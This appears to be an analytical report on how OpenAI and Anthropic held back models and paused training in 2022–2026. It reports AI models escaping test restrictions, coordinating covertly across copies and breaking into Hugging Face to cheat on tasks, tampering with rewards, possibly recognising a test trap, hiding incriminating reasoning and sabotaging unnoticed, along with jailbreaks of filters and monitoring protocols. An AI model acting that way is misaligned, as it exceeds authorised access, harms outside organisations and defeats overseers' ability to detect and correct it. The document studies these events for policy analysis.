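| First Claude (Anthropic) | Spring 2022 to March 2023 | Not wanting to speed up AI progress | Public models nearly caught up |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | August 2022 to March 2023 | Testing and safety training | OpenAI judged the model ready |
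| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April to June 2026 | Hacking ability | Anthropic released a successor with new filters |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Part of June 2026, on US government orders | A way around the filters | A better filter |
| Unnamed new models (Anthropic) | Autumn 2026, still in force on 30 November | Filters not good enough | Not over |
| One unnamed model, inside Anthropic only | Unknown | Testing and stronger monitoring | Unknown |

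### Three early holds

When OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any piece of text, it published only a small version. It released larger ones in May and August 2019 and the full model in November. OpenAI gave up almost nothing by waiting, because it had no product to sell. The delay also offered less protection as time passed. In August, two young researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full model, which they thought anyone could make for about $50,000 in computing. In its charter, OpenAI had predicted that safety concerns would lead it to publish less, but it set no threshold for doing so. Critics accused the company of seeking publicity, and GPT-2 did become famous as the model too dangerous to release. But OpenAI also spent nine months releasing the model in stages and looking for misuse, which it had no need to do if it wanted only attention.

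Anthropic's first Claude is better evidence of sincerity. The company trained it in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and by one estimate it had 100 million monthly users within two months. Anthropic released Claude the following March, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This may have been the most expensive hold, though nobody knows whether a small, unknown company with few machines could have repeated ChatGPT's success. In an interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei's host raised the cynical view that Anthropic's mission is all marketing. The hold is good evidence against this, since the public heard about it only as it was ending. It also illustrates the replaceability argument, because the race that Anthropic had hoped not to start began anyway.

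OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later. It spent the time testing the model and training it to refuse harmful requests, which also made it a better product. OpenAI gave up little by waiting, since it could launch ChatGPT on an older model in the meantime. The hold was also incomplete, because Microsoft put GPT-4 into its Bing chatbot five weeks before OpenAI's own launch. Google had by then announced a rival chatbot. Forecasters consulted by OpenAI predicted that waiting another six months would slow the race between developers. OpenAI published that prediction with the model but did not wait the extra six months.

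Neither company had a safety framework in 2022, so none could have required these holds.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In early April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, mainly so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers did. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that the company withheld it from the public partly because it was extremely good at getting past cybersecurity defences. Anthropic began selling a model of the same class to the public on 9 June, about nine weeks after the announcement and at least fifteen weeks after the first known use of Mythos Preview inside the company.

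In the test report published with Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, whose thresholds do not cover hacking, did not require it to withhold the model. Withholding it was a cautious, seemingly costly choice that no written promise required, and it came only weeks after the company had dropped its promise to pause.

Mythos Preview never went on general sale. Anthropic replaced it with two versions of a newer model. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes them as identical except for limits on what users of one version can do. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5, the public version, passes requests on some sensitive topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards in Mythos 5 and released it to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure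 providers.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the release came for a company that had thought no existing safeguards sufficient. Anthropic admitted that, to release the model "both safely and quickly", it had made the filters so cautious that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. Annoying some customers to shorten the hold is reasonable if the filters do stop harmful requests. Within two days, though, Anthropic was changing course after criticism that it had quietly downgraded certain requests.

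OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale later in April, with its own filters, and the UK's AI Security Institute found it about as good at hacking tasks as Mythos Preview. Holding back Mythos Preview still gave defenders a few weeks' head start, but Anthropic could not have kept such abilities from the public for long by itself.

The commercial cost is hard to see in Anthropic's accounts. The hold fell almost entirely in the second quarter of 2026, when revenue more than doubled. Revenue might have grown faster if Mythos Preview had been on general sale, but customers were evidently willing to buy the company's other models.

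A shortage of computing power may have made the decision easier, because a model with few users needs little of it, but the shortage probably wasn't the main reason. Anthropic was still short of computing power in the third quarter, after putting Fable 5 on general sale, and it could have limited demand by charging a high price instead of choosing customers by what they did.

Publicity is harder to dismiss as a motive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, recalls that the company at first thought the model too dangerous to release, which is also how people remember GPT-2. That description does more for a product's reputation than most advertising could. The hold also helped Anthropic politically. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, used Mythos Preview as his main example of why AI now needs binding regulation. But these benefits would have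 been small if the danger had been invented, and the institute's tests suggest that it was real. Safety is the best explanation for the hold, though publicity offset some of what the company lost by holding the model back.

### A hold that Anthropic did not choose

Later in June, the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's new models after someone found a jailbreak. Access returned around 1 July, at most about three weeks after the launch. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocked the jailbreak in more than 99 percent of cases.

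This was the only one of the seven holds that the developer could not choose to end. It also casts some doubt on Anthropic's judgement in June, since the company had ended its own hold because of safeguards that failed almost at once. The 99 percent figure is reassuring only about the technique already found.

Amodei had asked for something similar in his June essay. He wanted outside experts to test the most powerful models and the government to be able to block or reverse a release, with protection against arbitrary decisions. The US government had already taken a smaller step. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* reports that the week before Fable 5's release, President Trump signed an order asking companies to hand over new models 30 days before general release. If every American developer complied, none would lose ground to the others by waiting a month.

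### The autumn pause

Anthropic had been unhappy with its filters for some time before it paused. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, says the company chose a "wider safety margin" because the model was better at hacking, and would keep blocking some harmless uses while it improved its classifiers. Anthropic still released the model, and even let every user search source code for vulnerabilities, which is close to what had worried it about Mythos Preview in April.

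By 30 November, when Amodei announced the pause on general release, the company had decided that its classifiers were not good enough for "more capable models". Johnson quotes him as writing that this meant "pushing back some model launches", but Amodei did not name the models or say when the pause began.

Three weeks earlier, on 9 November, the company had released Fable 5.2 to all users. It may have begun the pause after that date, or begun it earlier and not counted Fable 5.2 as a new frontier model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) calls the two models upgrades of existing ones, though it is a little awkward to exempt a model that the company advertises as its best for technical work. Amodei's wording fits both readings, since filters that fall short for "more capable models" could still be good enough for those already on sale. Either way, the pause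 applies to whatever comes after Fable 5.2, but it leaves room for limited releases, such as giving a new model to the vetted organisations that now use Mythos 5.2.

The pause had therefore probably done Anthropic little harm by the time Amodei announced it. The company released Fable 5.1 twelve weeks after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 ten weeks after that. At the same pace, customers would expect the next version between mid-January and early February 2027. Some launches must have been due sooner, since Amodei says the company pushed them back. A delay into the spring would be a much harder test, since OpenAI already sells its own leading model, Astra, and would benefit from a long gap.

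Anthropic's policy does not seem to have required this hold either. It requires the company to delay a release only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all its close competitors are demonstrably safe, and Amodei claimed neither. He did not specify which kind of misuse worried him. If the weak filters are the biological ones, the policy may have played some part, because Anthropic plans to keep its existing protections against biological misuse whatever its rivals do. Amodei also did not publish the standard that the filters must meet, so outsiders will have to take the company's word that they are good enough.

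A shortage of computing power is an even weaker explanation here than in April. Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens (pieces of words) that a customer sends and $40 per million that the model writes, a fifth less than Fable 5 cost at launch. It also began selling a faster mode. A company trying to ration computing power would be more likely to raise prices, though the unreleased models may be much more expensive to run.

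In September, Thompson (2026) argued in *Frontier Overhangs* that the leading developers may be sincere about slowing down, but that doing so would also help them strategically by giving them time to reduce the "overhangs" that advancing models create. This is plausible, because a developer loses less by withholding its next model if customers have not yet worked out how to use the current one.

Fear of the government may matter more. After June, Anthropic knew that a bad jailbreak could get its best model taken off the market. Another one, in a more capable model, might bring harsher restrictions. In August, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, argued more broadly that developers were fitting overly aggressive classifiers to reassure regulators, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic和OpenAI，模型越强越“不敢发布*, a Chinese financial news item. If he is right, safety and self-interest both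 favoured the autumn pause, and outsiders can't tell how far Anthropic would have gone for safety alone.

The essay itself brought publicity, and Amodei used the pause as evidence that Anthropic accepts "costly delays". He also claimed that the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, partly agrees. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by pressures that are not obvious. Anthropic's record in 2026 fits this description quite well.

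### The model that employees could not fully use

Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting its use while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. This is the most unusual hold on the list, because a model restricted inside the company can't help much with research and the public would never have known if Anthropic had gone ahead. Publicity is therefore a poor explanation for the delay, though it may be why Amodei disclosed it.

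Anthropic's August risk report describes a review process that precedes internal deployment, so employees may have had a formal opportunity to object. It is unclear whether that process led to the delay or how long the delay lasted.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks developers are wrong to use a model internally when they are afraid to release it. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) summarises his argument: letting the public use a powerful model is risky, but using it to build its successor is riskier, so a company that isn't confident enough to release a model should certainly not use it to build the next one. Patel would start any waiting period before such research only when the model is public.

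This argument is good for models whose own behaviour is in doubt, but less convincing for the autumn pause, where the stated worry was misuse. Anthropic can trust its employees not to attack a power station even if its filters would not stop a stranger from trying. Patel's rule would also give a developer a reason to release a model early, so that the period it sets begins sooner.

### The holds nobody announced

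We know about all these cases because a company or government chose to disclose them, and in several the news came late. OpenAI didn't say when it had finished GPT-4 until it released the model. Dylan Patel said in August that an Anthropic model called Metis had finished training in February and was still unreleased. Anthropic's August risk report assesses a model identified only as "Model 2". Metis and Model 2 could each be on hold for safety, too expensive to offer widely, or not good enough to sell.

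The known cases probably make developers look more cautious than they are. A developer has good reason to announce a hold that makes it look responsible, but little reason to disclose that its managers considered one and decided against it. Outsiders would need to know about both kinds of decision to judge how often safety concerns lead to a hold. Developers do not routinely publish a list of every model they finish, with the dates when training ended, employees began using it and customers got it. Such a list would at least reveal unexplained gaps between those dates.

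## When have developers stopped training?

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of its training twice. As far as outsiders know, neither stopped all of it, and both kept selling their existing models throughout. Three of the four halts followed incidents in which the company's models had taken unauthorised actions on outside computers. The fourth, Anthropic's delay in November, did not follow such an incident, so it is better evidence that a developer will slow down by choice, though its effect on AI progress is a few days according to one forecast.

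| Halt | What stopped | What continued | Did a framework require it? | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to August | Reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | Smaller runs, and work on Astra that met new security rules | In part | In stages during August. The two weeks were over before the company announced them |
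| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, and some hacking tests | Other reinforcement learning | No | 31 August, when most of the work had resumed |
| OpenAI, September to October | Training, testing and tool use of its newest models | Sales of released models | Arguably | Late September, while the halt was in force |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model | Other research | No | 30 November, after the delay had begun |

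### The breach of Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI trained several research models that it did not intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what one of them did in July, while OpenAI was testing the model's hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the model's safeguards for the tests and tried to keep it off the internet. Many copies of the model, working on separate tasks, found ways to exchange messages and get online, then broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own research network.

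The copies were mostly trying to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the copies discussed with one another were among those 198.

OpenAI could have stopped sooner. One of its teams had noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how far this had gone. Staff repaired the faults they had found and the tests resumed. Within about a week, the copies were inside Hugging Face. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed an attack. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring models' reasoning but had not used it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. As this episode shows, a company can end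 a pause after repairing the fault it knows about while a worse one is still in place.

OpenAI's capability thresholds would not have prevented any of this. The model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, one level below Critical. Astra, the first model rated Critical, was not involved in the breach. The framework's promise to halt depends on how capable a model is, so an accident involving a less capable model does not trigger it.

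### OpenAI's halts in August

Right after the breach, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and it held back its largest planned run for longer.

The public learned of this gradually. In early August, an OpenAI employee told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra and was pausing any work on the model that did not meet stricter security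 rules. OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause on 18 August.

It is unclear how much of this the framework required. Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing Astra's development because the framework required it, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also described the framework as a commitment to pause at the Critical level. But OpenAI has said it paused reinforcement learning to secure its training systems after the breach, which the framework did not cover. OpenAI also never reported stopping all work on Astra. By 18 August, some of the model's training and testing met the new rules and was going ahead.

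OpenAI may still have kept its promise. The framework requires a halt in development only until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI concluded on the evening of 6 August that Astra might be Critical, and published a list of stricter controls the next day. On a generous reading, the required halt was over within a day. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, the framework required safeguards for use inside the company, and work that lacked them stopped until it complied. The framework therefore probably made OpenAI develop Astra more carefully without making it stop development.

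The halts slowed OpenAI's research. The company wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. It estimated that ongoing monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing as running the monitored models. OpenAI gave safety and alignment research priority in moving to the more secure systems, so the work it most wanted to continue restarted first.

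Its main rival, Anthropic, did not offer to join. Axios reported that Anthropic believed its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might make such a pause necessary.

### Restarting the run and releasing Astra

OpenAI's largest training run was still on hold on 26 August, and the company restarted it on 28 August. The hold lasted at most 39 days, counting from the day OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face attack.

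On 18 August, OpenAI said it would gather more evidence from smaller runs before restarting. When it announced the restart on 1 September, it explained that its new safety and security requirements were in place. The smaller runs may have gone well, but the announcement included no results from them and no standard they had to meet. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

The same announcement rated Astra Critical, the level at which OpenAI's framework calls for a halt. OpenAI had restarted a training run for future versions of Astra four days earlier. This probably did not breach the framework, since the company had specified its safeguards by then, but it would have surprised a reader who expected "Critical" to mean "stop".

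Astra went on sale on 3 September. A Critical rating does not prohibit a release if OpenAI judges that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and it judged that they did. It limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, and added monitoring that could stop a task if the model seemed to be exceeding its authority. It also published test results:

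- Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in a set of attempts to get round its restrictions on hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- In a simulation based on the July breach, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests. Astra never did.

The second result is less reassuring than it looks. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical review on LessWrong, argues that Astra may have recognised the trap, and that a sudden fall to zero should worry people because a model that misbehaves only when it expects to get away with it would score just as well. A fall of a half or three quarters would have reassured the reviewer more. Treating a perfect score as bad news is awkward, but the objection has force here because Astra was also harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra was less likely than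 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed when testers told it to. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not prove a model reliable in other settings.

The review cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that the US government had tested Astra and asked for no changes. The reviewer doubts that the testers understood the danger well enough for this to mean much.

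Later events better show how much the pause had slowed OpenAI. The company disclosed that it had been training a new internal model since 28 August, and that the model's performance in mathematics and other areas was unprecedented. The large run had restarted that day, so it was probably the one producing this model. On 1 September, OpenAI put about 10,000 copies of the model to work on one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of unsolved mathematics questions. They finished four days later. If a few days of training are enough to pass Astra, the reviewer wrote, "these pauses in training are not going to end up meaning very much".

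That is probably too pessimistic, because the pause was meant to secure the training systems, and a more capable model makes this more important. But the model's greater capability also makes the timing troubling. Weeks after copies of one model had organised themselves without permission, OpenAI was running thousands of copies of a much stronger model that had been in training for only a few days. OpenAI had introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before employees use it, so either the new model passed them very quickly or the company did not apply them to this work.

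### Anthropic's halt in August

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. The outside company running the tests had left an internet connection open by mistake. Five days later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests. As in OpenAI's case, the models were running without their usual protections so that testers could measure what they could do.

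Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) disclosed that the company had paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own tests, while it strengthened the test environments. It had also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for "several weeks" and built a classifier to catch models trying to escape. Most reinforcement learning had since resumed, but some tasks were waiting for manual review by staff or for a better classifier.

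Anthropic suspected that reinforcement learning teaches models to behave recklessly when the training tasks can be solved by cheating, or only by cheating. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real training tasks that had turned out to allow cheating. In simulations, the model attacked outside systems, tampered with its own rewards and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. The experiment supports stopping training to remove bad tasks even when no model is near a capability threshold, because the training itself may be creating the danger.

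Nothing in Anthropic's framework, whose thresholds do not cover hacking, required the halt.

The dates fit poorly with what Anthropic told Axios in August. If it paused training for several weeks and had resumed most of it by the 31st, the pause was probably under way, or had just ended, when the company suggested that its guardrails made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary. Anthropic may have meant that its models had not behaved as badly as OpenAI's, but readers would not have guessed that it was doing something similar.

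OpenAI's two-week halt fell somewhere between 20 July and 18 August, so it may well have overlapped with Anthropic's. Each company stopped without being able to count on the other to do the same, and announced its halt after most of the work had resumed. If both had announced their halts at the start, they would have had the beginnings of a coordinated pause. Anthropic released a new model, Fable 5.1, to the public the day after its announcement, and Astra followed two days later.

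Both companies then called for joint action. Anthropic said that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible". Sam Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals at a staff meeting in September, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI was so short of computing power at the time that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, so slower training would also have helped its business.

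### OpenAI stops a second time

No coordinated pause followed, and in late September OpenAI again paused training alone. On 20 September, one of its models had evaded network restrictions during a training task and reached someone else's public chatbot, according to a Chinese state broadcaster's report carried by the Beijing News. KQED also reported that the company's agents had probed government websites in unexpected ways. OpenAI considered the chatbot incident less serious than its earlier ones, but it still paused training and testing of its newest generation of models and stopped them from using tools. It resumed in October with better security and no internet access.

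The framework arguably required this halt. It calls for safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk while a Critical model is in development, and the new models were presumably at least as capable as Astra. If OpenAI no longer trusted its safeguards, continuing would have been hard to justify under the framework.

The new monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a human team stepped in three minutes later, but the team took two and a half hours to end the task. Under the procedure that OpenAI had announced about a month earlier, in August, staff should pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. Staff missed that deadline unless the alert had a lower priority or the team had suspended the task before ending it.

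This halt is in some ways the strongest evidence that OpenAI is willing to stop. The incident was comparatively minor, the company announced the halt while it was in force, and it tied the restart to better safeguards instead of a date. OpenAI later said the halt had hurt its competitive position, though it did not say how much. No other developer is known to have stopped in response.

### Anthropic's delay in November

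Amodei announced the pretraining delay on the last day of the month when the run was due to start. He wrote that Anthropic had decided to require better security and alignment for its next generation of models than it then had, and that no actual or suspected incident had prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay does not affect models already on sale. Smaller-scale research also continues.

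Anthropic delayed one training run, for a period it chose itself. Its current framework did not require the delay, even though the company had told investors twenty days earlier that it had met its threshold for accelerated AI research. Its old framework would probably have required a longer halt, unless the company had invoked the exception for careless rivals.

There are signs that the time is going into real work. *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet Yicai (第一财经), reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the problems were, because AI now finds many minor flaws. The transfer of staff from building models to safety and security is another sign, since it would be expensive to fake.

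Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Amodei described most of these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported them in similar terms. Testing a rule before committing to it is reasonable, but the company can end an experiment whenever it likes. The 14-day wait is also less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to impose on every developer.

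OpenAI published its own essay the same day. The company proposed limiting how far AI may surpass human intelligence and raising the limit as safety techniques improve. It wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that made people lose control of their future. As far as outsiders know, OpenAI did not match Anthropic's delay. But it had halted its own training in September, so this isn't strong evidence that it was taking advantage of the delay.

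### Six weeks or three days?

The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous abilities by a median of two to three days. The group makes such estimates by adding a policy to a computer model of AI development and calculating how much later AI reaches various milestones. Its forecasts are rough because they are medians of wide distributions.

A likely reason a 42-day delay would have so small an effect is that researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime. If the next model is ready in mid-June instead of May, it can use what they learned in those extra weeks, so it should be somewhat better than the May model would have been. The model after that may hardly be late at all.

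Amodei can still reasonably call six weeks "very substantial", because in the example customers would have to use an older model for that long and a competitor could take the lead. But if Anthropic then makes up nearly all the lost time, the public gains little extra time to prepare for dangerous abilities.

The 14-day wait does better by this measure. Lifland's group predicts that if Anthropic applied it to every new model while AI took over a growing share of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A single trial would achieve much less.

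The small figure counts less against the delay's stated purpose, which was better security and alignment. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft even if it barely changed when dangerous abilities arrive. But nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much safer the model will be, and the company has not published the standard it wants to reach.

Lifland called the essay a step in the right direction, but he wants much more. His group favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. It thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. If that is right, the short delays that each company could make alone would not solve the problem.

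### Willingness to pause alone

By the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI had each stopped some training without waiting for an agreement, and both were still among the leading developers, despite the fears that led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause in February. Competition therefore does not make every unilateral pause impossible.

The summer halts are still weak evidence about what OpenAI or Anthropic would do under a promise to pause, because a company may well prefer to stop after a public accident, whatever it has promised and whatever its competitors are doing. Both companies' models had got into other organisations' computers, and a second break-in through the same weakness could have brought lawsuits or government restrictions.

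The November delay is a better test, since Anthropic had no accident to answer for. But it came after months of public argument about slowing down, and less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading. The delay also brought publicity and did not hurt the share price. Anthropic may be sincerely willing to slow down, but only when the sacrifice is small.

No halt lasted long enough for a rival to pull clearly ahead, so the halts don't show what a company would do in that case. Anthropic released two more public models between its halts. Of the two companies, only OpenAI has said publicly that a halt hurt it competitively, and it still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, within weeks of its first halt.

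Almost everything known about the halts comes from the companies that made them. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI under control, investigated the alignment failures behind the Hugging Face breach, but that is different from checking whether OpenAI stopped training and for how long. I have no reason to think either company invented a halt.

 

Anthropic's account includes embarrassing details, such as staff dismissing valid warnings about flawed training tasks. But both companies decided what to disclose and when.

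Anthropic's August account also gave the first detailed description of steps the company had taken months earlier. In February, it threw away three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview after the model began gaming its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and took some researchers off pretraining and reinforcement learning. These steps probably slowed Anthropic down more than some pauses that made headlines.

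Yicai reports that Anthropic will postpone pretraining again if it has not met its safety standards by January. A second delay would be harder on the company than the first, because rivals will have had six more weeks to catch up and customers will be closer to noticing that the next model is late. If the run starts on time, outsiders will not be able to tell whether Anthropic met its standards or lowered them.

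## Can employees force a pause or prevent one?

So far, employees seem better placed to prevent a pause than to force one. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees made the board reverse its dismissal of Sam Altman. There is no public record of staff forcing a developer to stop a training run.

### Why staff have power, and why they may not use it

Few people know how to train a frontier model, and most of them already work for a developer, so a company that lost its pretraining team would struggle to replace it. Employees also see unreleased models and failed tests long before outsiders do. In a 2024 open letter quoted by The Hill, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic described themselves as "among the few people who can hold [AI companies] accountable".

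Employees who threaten to leave probably have more leverage now than they will in a few years. As AI does more of the programming and research, a walkout will slow a company less.

Many employees also have reasons to oppose a pause, including money. In September 2026, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* that Anthropic's share sale could value it at almost $2 trillion and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. Employees who hold shares would risk their own wealth by pushing for a long pause. But Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and senior staff usually hold the most shares. Having money at stake evidently doesn't stop employees from worrying, though it may affect what they do about it.

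Another reason is that some employees believe their own employer is the safest company to lead. Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation Nolan reported, said that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they expect every rival to be less responsible. This is the replaceability argument again, and employees can also apply it to themselves by reasoning that someone less careful will do the work if they refuse. A person who believes this may oppose a pause out of conscience, and offers of money or job security would not change their mind.

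### The revolt at OpenAI

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The company's president, Greg Brockman, quit in solidarity. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it despite having voted for the dismissal. Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a mostly new board.

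The board had not ordered a pause, and the interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, said that it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. But it did have the power to halt OpenAI's work. Newton (2023), in *OpenAI's alignment problem*, recalls asking board member Helen Toner whether she would use that power if the time came, and says she avoided the question. After the revolt, any director considering a halt had to consider that the staff might leave.

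The employees' threat to leave was believable because Microsoft had offered them all jobs, so they would have lost little by leaving. They also wanted something the board could do in a day. Loyalty to Altman clearly mattered, but the employees also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and his dismissal put that sale in doubt. Investors wanted him back too, so the staff did not defeat the board alone.

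A board that ordered a long pause could face a similar revolt, especially if a rival offered to hire the whole research team. If the board could show employees a frightening test result, it might do better than the 2023 board, which barely explained itself. By 2026, its staff would also have been more sympathetic.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading developers published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They said each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

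The AI workers wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party checking that everyone did, but they did not ask any company to stop. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the statement's first-day list of 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total later passed 1,300. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. Altman did not, but Axios reported that he said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement within hours. Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that xAI was conspicuously missing.

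The statement had far less force behind it than the 2023 letter.

| | OpenAI, November 2023 | "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of staff who signed | More than 90 percent | About 10 percent at Anthropic, 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google DeepMind |
| Addressed to | Their own board | The US government |
| Request | Reinstate Altman and resign | Help develop ways to slow AI development |
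| Threat | To leave for Microsoft | None |

The 2026 percentages are rough because they use LinkedIn's employee counts. They also understate the signatories' importance, since many were senior and at least five from OpenAI listed pretraining as their field. Still, nearly a quarter of the first-day signatories withheld their names. Some may have signed before they knew their employers would approve, but their anonymity is a sign of how exposed people can feel even when they make a mild request.

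Mowshowitz defends the statement's mildness because he thinks the organisers got about as many important signatures as they could for a statement this strong, partly by separating preparation for a slowdown from the decision to begin one. He quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who complained that the text was "softpedaling" a danger that could destroy civilisation. Both are probably right, since a demand to stop training would have been clearer, but many of the executives who signed would have refused.

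A joint statement can also help employees learn what their counterparts at other companies think. Google and OpenAI staff gave this reason for an earlier letter on military AI, writing that pressure on each company to give in works only "if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Knowing this could make a joint pause easier if the race is an assurance game, but it would help less in a prisoner's dilemma.

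### Did the letter lead to the August halts?

Some people in the industry thought employees could force a pause, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Nolan quotes an OpenAI researcher known as Roon, who had signed the statement, as asking, "Pacing the frontier success story?" A week later, she wrote that the companies had paused training partly in response to the letter, but she cited no one at either company saying so.

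The timing suggests that the letter didn't force OpenAI to pause. The company began restricting its models right after it discovered the breach, about a week before the letter came out. Around the day the letter was published, Altman was already saying that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. The letter could have influenced the two-week halt in reinforcement learning, since, as TechSpot pointed out, OpenAI never said when its slowdown started. But OpenAI attributes the halt to the breach and Astra's hacking ability, and doesn't mention the letter. Altman also said, in a remark quoted by Mowshowitz, that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

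When Anthropic disclosed its halt, it mentioned the letter but distinguished the two. It described the halt as a company putting safety ahead of speed in its own work, whereas the letter was about coordination across the industry. Anthropic had also suggested in mid-August that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, which makes it less likely that it paused to satisfy its staff.

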